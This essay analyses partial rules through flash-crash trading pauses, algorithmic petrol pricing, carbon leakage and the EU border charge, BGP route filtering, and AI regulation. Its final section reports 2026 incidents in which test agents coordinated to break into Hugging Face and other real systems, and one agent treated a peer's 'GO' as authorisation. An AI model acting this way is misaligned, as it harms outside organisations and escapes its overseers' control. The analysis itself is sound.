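Suppose buyers in New York want 900 shares of a company at about $38, while buyers on a smaller exchange want only 100 at that price. The next-highest bid on the smaller exchange is a one-cent "stub quote". Stub quotes were absurd offers from market makers, firms that had a duty to keep quoting prices at which they would buy and sell. If New York slows down and an order to sell 300 shares goes to the smaller exchange, 100 shares sell for about $38 and the other 200 for a penny each.

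The market makers who posted stub quotes followed the letter of a rule but no longer did the job it was meant to secure. The crash therefore involved market makers who were bound by a rule but had stopped buying, as well as exchanges that had no trading slowdown.

CFTC and SEC staff treated the idea that the New York slowdown had done harm as a hypothesis, and noted that others believed the slowdown had helped by attracting buyers. In their final report, in September 2010, the agencies gave more weight to one very large automated sale of share-index futures (contracts to trade at a later date) and to the many traders who withdrew as prices fell.

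At 2:45 that afternoon, an automatic safeguard in the futures market stopped trading in the main share-index contract for five seconds, after which the price rebounded. The contract traded on only one exchange, so the pause bound everyone who wanted to trade it, though they could still buy and sell funds that tracked the same index. The price might have recovered without the pause, so the rebound doesn't show that the pause worked because it covered everyone trading the contract.

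Shortly before 2:40 p.m., two exchanges stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, a sister exchange of the NYSE. The rules allowed them to do this if Arca repeatedly took more than a second to respond. This spared their customers a delay but may also have cut them off from buyers. Arca was the main exchange for almost all exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that people can trade like a single share. These funds made up about 70 per cent of the securities in which exchanges cancelled trades because prices had fallen by 60 per cent or more. Staff had not established whether the disconnection caused these falls.

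Regulators responded by binding more exchanges. In June 2010 the SEC approved rules under which exchanges pause trading in a share whose price moves by 10 per cent or more within five minutes (SEC 2010). The aim, quoted in FOW's *Circuit breakers come into force on US stocks and options*, was to ensure that "all markets pause simultaneously". The pauses first covered the 500 companies in the S&P 500 index. By that November, according to a CFTC transcript, they also covered the Russell 1000 index and several hundred funds. The SEC banned stub quotes the same month, and in 2012 it approved limits that keep trades in each share within a moving price band.

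Applying trading pauses more widely has not ended such episodes. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted trading almost 1,300 times in fewer than 500 securities, most of them funds. Traders found it hard to price a fund when some of the shares in it were not trading. A common pause stops sellers from moving to another exchange but does not ensure that there are buyers.

### Petrol stations that match every cut

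German petrol stations must report every price change to a government office, which passes the prices on to websites and navigation systems. The government introduced this system in 2013 to help drivers find cheap petrol, but it also lets every station watch its rivals' prices. In 2017, software that automatically sets petrol prices became widely available in Germany.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied prices at every station in the country from 2016 to 2018. Nobody publishes a list of stations that use the software, so they inferred adoption from each station's pricing. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of three things changed abruptly within four weeks: how often it adjusted its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals.

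Assad, Clark and colleagues then compared postcodes that had exactly two stations. Average margins were no different where one station had adopted the software than where neither had, but they were 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38 per cent, higher where both had. That adds €1.60 to the price of filling a 50-litre tank. In the published version (2024), they report the same pattern in markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted.

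An example shows why both stations might need the software. Suppose each sells 100 litres an hour at a margin of 12 cents, earning €12 an hour. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and wins half of its rival's customers, it sells 150 litres at a margin of 10 cents and earns €15. Once the rival matches the cut, each sells 100 litres at 10 cents and earns €10. If prices reset every 12 hours, cutting first pays only if the rival takes more than 4.8 hours to respond.

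A manager who checks prices twice a day may be slow to match a rival's price cut, but a program can respond within minutes. If only one station has a program, it can still profit by undercutting its slower rival. If both do, neither gains by cutting first, and prices can stay high without any agreement.

Other results fit this explanation. In markets where both stations had adopted, Assad and colleagues found that a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a rise. Margins began to increase only about a year after both had adopted, as we would expect if the programs needed time to learn. Stations with no competitor in their postcode had no significant change in margins. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, their margins should have risen too.

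A station might also adopt the software because its margins are about to change for some other reason. To deal with this, Assad and colleagues used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as an *instrument*, meaning something that makes adoption more likely and affects margins only through adoption. The method would fail if brands changed their pricing policy at the same time as they promoted the software.

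Some of the estimates depended on how the researchers identified adopters. The 2021 version counted about 30 per cent of stations as adopters and put the average increase in margins at 9 per cent. In a summary of a later version, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) give about 20 per cent of stations and an average increase of 15 per cent. Where every station had adopted, the estimated increase hardly changed, at almost 40 per cent.

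Matching every price cut is a norm of restraint among sellers, and it worked because it covered all of them, just as full coverage would make restraint work on the aquifer. But drivers, who were not part of the arrangement, paid for this restraint. A single station without the software was enough to keep margins down. People who benefit when a norm fails should therefore want some agents to stay outside it.

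Competition law already prohibited stations from agreeing to fix their prices. Clark and Ershov point out that firms that separately decide to buy software would not break the law in most countries, because they have not communicated. The programs, and possibly their suppliers, turned out to be the agents that mattered. If rivals buy from the same supplier, it can pass information between them and coordinate their prices. Clark and Ershov could not observe which software each station used, so they cannot separate the effect of a common supplier from that of different programs learning to match one another.

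Most of the remedies discussed would bind more agents. Regulators could test pricing programs in simulated markets before firms use them, or forbid particular pricing rules in the code. In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested that it might become necessary to regulate the outside firms that supply the programs.

Regulators have also tried to stop software from passing private information between competitors. By 2023 the US software company RealPage, whose program recommends rents to landlords, faced more than 20 lawsuits alleging that it helped them coordinate. In November 2025 the US Justice Department proposed a settlement that would let landlords keep using the program but stop it from using competitors' current private data to recommend rents. This remedy would have little effect on German petrol stations, because their prices are public.

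### Measuring carbon leakage

Since 2005, the European Union has required power stations and heavy industry to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The rule does not bind factories in most other countries, although their emissions do just as much harm. It still affects them through prices. If permits make European steel more expensive, foreign steelworks win orders and emit more. If Europe burns less coal and gas, these fuels become cheaper for everyone else. The standard argument for ignoring price effects fails here because they lead to extra emissions, which harm people directly.

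Economists first estimated this leakage with models of world trade. In 2014 Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion combined 25 such studies, whose estimates mostly ranged from 5 to 25 per cent and averaged about 14 per cent. The average fell to about 6 per cent when the models included a border charge on imports. By the leakage formula for the aquifer, 14 per cent would mean that a rule had to bind five farms rather than four before it benefited them.

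Studies of what actually happened in Europe have mostly found less leakage. In 2019, Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan examined European manufacturers' trade and found no evidence that the permit system had caused leakage. In 2022, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues reported on about 1,100 multinational companies and found no sign that they had shifted emissions out of Europe between 2007 and 2014.

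The models usually assumed a stricter rule than the one Europe had, so low leakage there does not show that they were wrong. Permits cost less than €10 a tonne for most of the time from 2012 to 2017, and manufacturers that seemed likely to move abroad got most of theirs free. The price had risen to about €100 by early 2023, and low leakage when permits were cheap and partly free is little evidence of how much leakage an expensive system would cause.

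Some studies have found larger shifts in emissions to places without limits. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2015 that the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that set limits only for richer countries, raised the emissions from making the goods those countries imported from countries without limits by about 8 per cent. Harrison Fell and Peter Maniloff estimated in 2018 that power stations near the north-eastern United States had undone roughly half of the reduction from a cap on emissions from power stations in that region. Electricity generation can shift quickly because power from another state is a perfect substitute for local power and the lines already exist, whereas moving a cement works takes years.

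In the aquifer example, a single exemption was ruinous when leakage exceeded about 61 per cent. None of these estimates is that high, but the electricity estimate is close enough that the average across industries would be a poor guide.

### The border charge

The EU addresses leakage through its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which began to impose costs on 1 January 2026 after two years in which importers only had to report. Importers of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen must buy certificates for the carbon dioxide emitted in making these goods, at a price that follows the price of EU permits.

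Mondaq's *European Union Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* explains that the duty falls on the importer in the EU, although foreign producers have to supply much of the data. The EU has no authority over a steelworks in Türkiye, but it can decide what enters its own market. It therefore makes the carbon price a condition of access, which a steelworks can ignore if it does not sell to the EU.

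Suppose making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and a certificate costs €75. The charge is then €150 per tonne of steel. (At present it is much lower, because the EU reduces it to match the free permits its own producers still get. The EU is phasing out those permits by 2034.) If Türkiye charges the steelworks €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer can deduct €40 and pays €110. The total carbon cost is €150 either way, but Türkiye keeps €40 that would otherwise go to Europe.

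Exporting countries therefore have a reason to set their own carbon price. The EU now recognises carbon prices in Türkiye, China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom, among others, according to SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*. Importers may deduct only the carbon price that producers paid after any rebates, and only if the foreign scheme covers goods sold domestically as well as exports.

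Türkiye passed a climate law in July 2025 and issued rules for its own emissions permit market on 27 August 2026. *Navigating The 2026 Carbon Frontier* (2026), by the Turkish law firm Hergüner Bilgen Üçer, presents these as a response to the EU's policies. Installations that emit more than 50,000 tonnes a year will have to trade permits, while smaller ones on the list need only monitor and report their emissions. The timing suggests that the EU's carbon border charge mattered, but Türkiye also aims for net zero emissions by 2053 and might have set up a market anyway.

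The EU's carbon border charge (CBAM) exempts anyone who imports no more than 50 tonnes a year of the covered metals, cement and fertilisers. Mondaq's *Operationalisation And Simplification Of The EU CBAM* reports the claim that this exempts 90 per cent of importers. The EU set the threshold to keep at least 99 per cent of the emissions covered. If both figures are right, the charge covers almost all the emissions while binding only one importer in ten.

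The EU is also widening the area inside the border to include Norway and Iceland, which will apply the same charge from 1 January 2027. SteelOrbis' *EU to extend CBAM to Norway and Iceland from January 2027* notes that the 50-tonne limit will apply to an importer's total across the whole area. Otherwise an importer could bring 50 tonnes into each of the three customs territories without paying the charge.

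Foreign producers have other ways to avoid the charge. They can turn steel into screws or metal furniture, which the charge does not yet cover. They can also change where they sell their steel. Suppose a company has one clean steelworks and one dirty one, and sells half the output of each in Europe. It can send all the clean steel to Europe and sell the dirty steel elsewhere. The charge on its exports falls, but its total emissions stay the same. EU governments call this "harmful resource shuffling" if the company has no plan to clean up the dirty steelworks and pays no comparable carbon price.

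In December 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the charge to about 180 types of finished and semi-finished goods. EU governments later raised the number to about 200, and they also want importers of high-risk goods to prove that no harmful shuffling took place. According to Mondaq's *EU’s CBAM Downstream Extension And Anti-Circumvention Amendments*, the European Parliament adopted its position on 15 September 2026, and the first political talks to settle the differences were due on 20 October. The Commission also wants the power to exempt a good temporarily if the charge badly disrupts its price.

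It is too early to measure whether the charge reduces leakage, since importers do not have to hand over their first certificates until 2027. Even if it works, it cannot stop Europe's lower demand from making coal and gas cheaper elsewhere. It will also have little effect on foreign steelworks that sell only outside Europe.

### Networks that reject false routes

The internet consists of more than 70,000 separately run networks. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass this on. The system originally had no way to check these announcements, so any network could claim somebody else's addresses and receive the traffic meant for them. In April 2018, attackers claimed some of Amazon's addresses this way and used them to send a cryptocurrency website's visitors to a fake copy, stealing about $150,000.

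*Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (2026) distinguishes two forms of this attack. In the first, the hijacker announces the same address block as its owner, and some networks send their traffic to the hijacker while others send it to the owner. In the second, the hijacker announces a smaller block inside the owner's. This can attract traffic from everywhere, because routers follow the most specific announcement they have.

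The main defence is *route-origin validation*, which works in three steps.

1. The owner of a block publishes a signed record of which network may announce it, and how small a part of it that network may announce separately.
2. Other networks compare the announcements they receive with these records.
3. A network that filters discards any announcement that contradicts a record.

The rule binds the networks that filter, but not the hijacker. They do not need the hijacker's consent, because they can refuse to pass on its announcement. Hobbes's reply to the Foole relied on this kind of exclusion. Filtering networks give up much less than the exchanges that cut themselves off from Arca, because they can reject one false route and still exchange all their other traffic with the network that sent it. However, an error in a record may lead networks to reject the rightful owner's announcement. *RPKI*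 (2024) concludes that the system of records is not yet stable enough but already limits the spread of false routes.

A record protects its owner only if other networks filter, and filtering only partly protects the network that does it. Suppose network A filters but its provider, B, does not. A hijacker announces a small part of a bank's address block. A rejects the announcement and keeps the bank's genuine route, which runs through B. But B has accepted the false route, so it sends A's traffic for the bank to the hijacker. A's operators cannot see the problem because A's own list of routes is correct.

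This is the stealthy risk in the title of the 2026 paper, which also cites an estimate that smaller-block attacks would still succeed 40 per cent of the time if 60 per cent of networks filtered. We would expect about that rate if each filtering network protected only itself. However, the benefit of filtering varies widely between networks. A network with no customers can at best protect its own traffic, while a provider that filters also keeps false routes from the networks that depend on it.

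Providers have a financial reason to filter out false routes, because they earn money by carrying customers' traffic and lose it if a hijacker diverts that traffic. *Keep Your Friends Close, but Your Routeservers Closer* (2023) found that most networks that filter are providers. Networks that aren't paid to carry traffic filter less often. Filtering at the exchange points where many networks meet does not stop false routes from spreading worldwide, because many networks also connect to each other directly. The paper therefore recommends more filtering by large providers. A rule that bound only large providers might do far more good than one that bound the same number of randomly chosen networks.

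Nobody knows exactly how many networks filter. The 2023 paper put the share at more than 27 per cent. The 2026 paper cites estimates ranging from several hundred networks to just over 3,000, and even the highest would be less than 5 per cent of the total. The studies use different methods and cannot test every network. A network may also appear to filter when its provider has already removed the false routes. *Towards a Rigorous Methodology for Measuring Adoption of RPKI Route Validation and Filtering* (2017) proposed a better test, in which researchers announce their own routes and change the matching records to see which networks respond.

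A more ambitious defence would check an announcement's whole path as well as its origin. Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013), in *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, asked 100 network operators how they would use such checks, then worked out what the checks would achieve while only some networks had them. Path checks added very little to origin checks under the policies operators were most likely to choose.

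Path checks are close to a weakest-link good, because every network on the path has to take part. If a random half of all networks took part, a path through four networks would be fully protected only one time in 16. A network can check an origin by itself. Engineers chose origin checks as the simpler defence, which also reduced the number of networks that a rule must bind before anyone benefits.

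### Comparing the bound with the free

In all these cases, the agents bound by the rule differed from the others before it took effect. Trading pauses applied to large companies first. Networks that filter are probably better run than the rest, so they may suffer fewer hijacks for reasons other than filtering. The EU gave free permits to the industries it thought most likely to move production abroad, so it is hard to tell whether those industries stayed because of the permits or had little reason to move anyway.

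Regulators have occasionally come close to choosing at random what a rule covers. In 2005 the SEC suspended some limits on short selling (betting that a price will fall) for every third share on a ranked list of large US shares. The exempt shares were therefore very similar to the others at the start.

Even random assignment would not solve the problem if the two groups affect each other. Suppose a carbon rule binds half of a group of identical factories, chosen by lot. The bound factories cut their emissions by 100 tonnes, but the others take over some of their orders and emit 14 tonnes more. A researcher comparing the two groups would conclude that the rule had saved 114 tonnes, when it had saved 86. Greater leakage makes the rule appear more successful. To avoid this error, researchers would have to compare whole markets that do not trade with each other, such as separate towns or aquifers.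 They cannot do this for the world's climate, because there is only one.

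## Case reports from AI developers and their agents

Regulators of share trading and carbon emissions knew roughly who the outsiders were. In the summer of 2026, however, two AI developers reported that AI agents they were testing had harmed people they had not expected the agents to reach. AI agents are language models that carry out tasks on a computer and choose each step themselves.

### Agents that could reach one another

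In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran them as tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company meant to keep these agents off the internet and apart from one another, but a shared service that supplied them with software linked them.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company,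 and broke into part of OpenAI's own research network.

The agents that found one another developed their own norms. They used words such as "hold", "veto" and "stop" to manage joint work, and when one agent asked the others to wait while it prepared its next step, they waited. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. These norms did not protect Hugging Face, just as the ten farms could keep a stable agreement to drain the villagers' pond, which would not protect the villagers.

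Some agents refused to take part, and OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical". If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the attackers were at most 3.5 per cent of the agents. Most of the rest probably never saw the messages, so they had nothing to refuse. The refusals could not prevent the attack, because any agent that discovered something useful could post it for all the others. Containing agents that share their discoveries is therefore a weakest-link good, like the levee.

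One agent hesitated because it was not authorized to run code on Hugging Face's systems. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead as if it now had permission. In von Wright's terms, the first agent mistook another subject of the rule for the authority that issued it.

### Real companies in a simulated exercise

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs of its own Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, meant that this was false, and neither company knew.

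The first organisation's web address matched the name of an invented company in the test, and Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of the organisation's data. The second was a security company that routinely installs new software to check it for malware. Claude published a harmful package, believing this was part of the exercise, and the company installed it. In the third case, a model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application.

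Even the figure of three organisations leaves people out, because the harmful package ran on 15 real systems and most of the other 14 presumably belonged to somebody else. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

### What six runs can show

A single failure disproves the belief that a group of agents cannot reach anyone, though it is weak evidence of how often such failures happen. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but in five of the six, Claude went after a real system only when it had trouble reaching the invented one. Among runs with such trouble, Claude broke into a real company in one in ten if there were 50 of them, or one in a thousand if there were 5,000. A search of that many runs can also miss cases.

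When the three models saw signs that their targets were real, the oldest carried on, the second concluded after all that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against concluding much from this, since each model faced a different situation.

Both developers also decided what to publish about themselves. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) relies on OpenAI's technical report for its account of the signs the company missed. METR provides a partial check because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from free use of the company's models. But OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the agreed scope left out earlier incidents in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own network. METR admits that while drafting its report, it also considered whether the report might discourage other developers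 from inviting investigators.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to find out whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. METR accepts that this could take months.

### Restraint that waits for rivals

OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident without waiting for other developers to do the same. It had its own reasons to pause, since the agents had broken into its network too. Developers are more reluctant to slow down alone when the danger comes from the whole industry.

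According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original safety policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. In it, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

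If Anthropic is right, a developer that pauses alone is more like a country that disarms alone than a farm that cuts its pumping alone. The claim depends on Anthropic being more careful than whoever would overtake it, and Anthropic is not an impartial judge of that. Anthropic also concedes that the situation has not yet arisen.

Anthropic still lists safeguards that it plans to maintain whatever its rivals do. For stronger measures it makes three conditional promises:

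- If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will match their level of safety and delay until it can.
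- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more, it will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The first two promises apply when Anthropic is far ahead or when all its rivals are careful. Neither applies to a close race with one careless rival, which is probably the most dangerous case. The second is also hard to trigger. If there are five relevant competitors and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of qualifying, all five will qualify only about a third of the time. If every developer adopted the same clause, none would have to go first, because the clause applies only once the others have acted. Hobbes set a weaker condition, requiring only that others be willing to lay down their rights.

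Anthropic can also rewrite the policy at any time. A policy that its author can repeal, like the laws of Hobbes's sovereign, gives others weak assurance. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks how far the company broke its promises by abandoning earlier commitments. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and kept the appendix on competitors.

### Calls to slow down together

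Many people inside the companies want a rule that covers more parties. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI developers wrote that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to make a joint slowdown possible.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma. It may be one, but the developers' statements can't establish whether it is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because in either game a developer has reason to say it would slow down if others did. In an assurance game this would be true, but in a prisoner's dilemma a developer that intends to race could say it to get the others to slow down.

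In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed three steps, each needing more participants than the last. First, each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. The second needs government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult, presumably in part because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

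OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should slow down, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he promised to admit evaluators too. Admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a developer than slowing down, but it could still matter because evaluators can tell each developer whether the others are keeping an agreement.

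Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Doing so would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because a model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of it. One of Anthropic's three incidents also involved an internal research model.

Governments were less receptive. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei does want to keep advanced chips from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. By Hobbes's reasoning about equal terms, China may well refuse a rule that comes with a permanent disadvantage.

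On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a signatory can stop complying without legal penalty. It does not cover developers that did not sign, including all those in China.

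### How much time a partial rule buys

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the project's earlier plan put international coordination first. Whether foreign developers would undo the effect of a domestic rule depends largely on how far they are behind US developers.

Suppose the bound developers are nine months ahead of the best outsider and slow to half speed. The outsider catches up after 18 months, when the most advanced AI is nine months behind where it would have been without the rule. If the bound developers stop completely, the outsider catches up after nine months, and the delay is again nine months. After that, the outsider's speed determines how fast the most advanced AI improves. A partial rule can therefore delay the most advanced AI by at most the bound developers' lead, and a longer delay requires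 binding the outsider too.

This assumes that the outsider's speed stays the same. The outsider might slow down if it had been copying the leaders, or speed up if it hired researchers who were tired of waiting.

### Laws for large developers

Developers cannot opt out of a law, but legislators often exempt small companies. Illinois's SB 315 binds only large developers, and Lawfare discusses AI bills that apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic also wants regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether such exemptions protect them. For example, a large customer might demand the same paperwork from a small supplier that the law requires from a large one.

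The threshold for the EU's carbon border charge is set in tonnes of imported goods, a measure closely related to the harm. Revenue is a much poorer guide to what a developer's models can do. A company that had raised $3 billion from investors but sold nothing could train a very powerful model and stay below a revenue threshold.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, also counts the computation used in training. It imposes its strictest duties only on developers that exceed both a computing threshold and $500 million in revenue. The company with no sales would not meet the revenue test, so it would have only the lighter duties.

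*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast developers could let AI improve itself. Amodei opposes a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Such a law would fit the Hugging Face case better than a law about public releases, if it covered internal models.

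### The agent, its developer or its operator

A rule about AI agents can apply to the agent, the developer that trained it, or the operator that puts it to work. OpenAI was both developer and operator in July, while a bank that rents an agent from a developer is only its operator.

Training an artificial agent to follow a rule has an advantage, whether or not the agent can be a party to that rule, because the agent is there when something unforeseen happens. Anthropic's newest model stopped on its own once it identified its target as real. OpenAI is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stop safely when a task is impossible. But a fine would mean nothing to such an agent, and even an agent that follows the rule can do harm if it has the facts wrong, as Claude did when it believed it was in a simulation.

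The case for binding the developer is that it makes the earlier decisions. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. OpenAI had also left off safeguards that it uses for its customers. In later trials, its ordinary ChatGPT set-up made attacks on infrastructure rarer, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The company produced these findings itself, with hindsight, but they concern choices that only it could have made.

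A developer has much less control once other people can download its model. OpenAI expects openly available models to reach comparable abilities soon, and an operator can remove a downloaded model's safeguards without telling anyone. A rule then has to bind the operator, who also decides which systems the agent can reach. But there may be thousands of operators, and few can examine how a model was trained.

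If both developer and operator are bound, each may leave the checking to the other. Suppose a company solely responsible for checking that a test is sealed off misses a fault 10 per cent of the time. If two companies share the duty and each relaxes enough to miss the fault 40 per cent of the time, both will miss it 16 per cent of the time, assuming their mistakes are independent. If each checks as carefully as it would alone, both will miss it only 1 per cent of the time. Anthropic says it is making its repairs as though it were solely responsible. A law could give developers and operators a reason to do the same by making each liable for all the damage.
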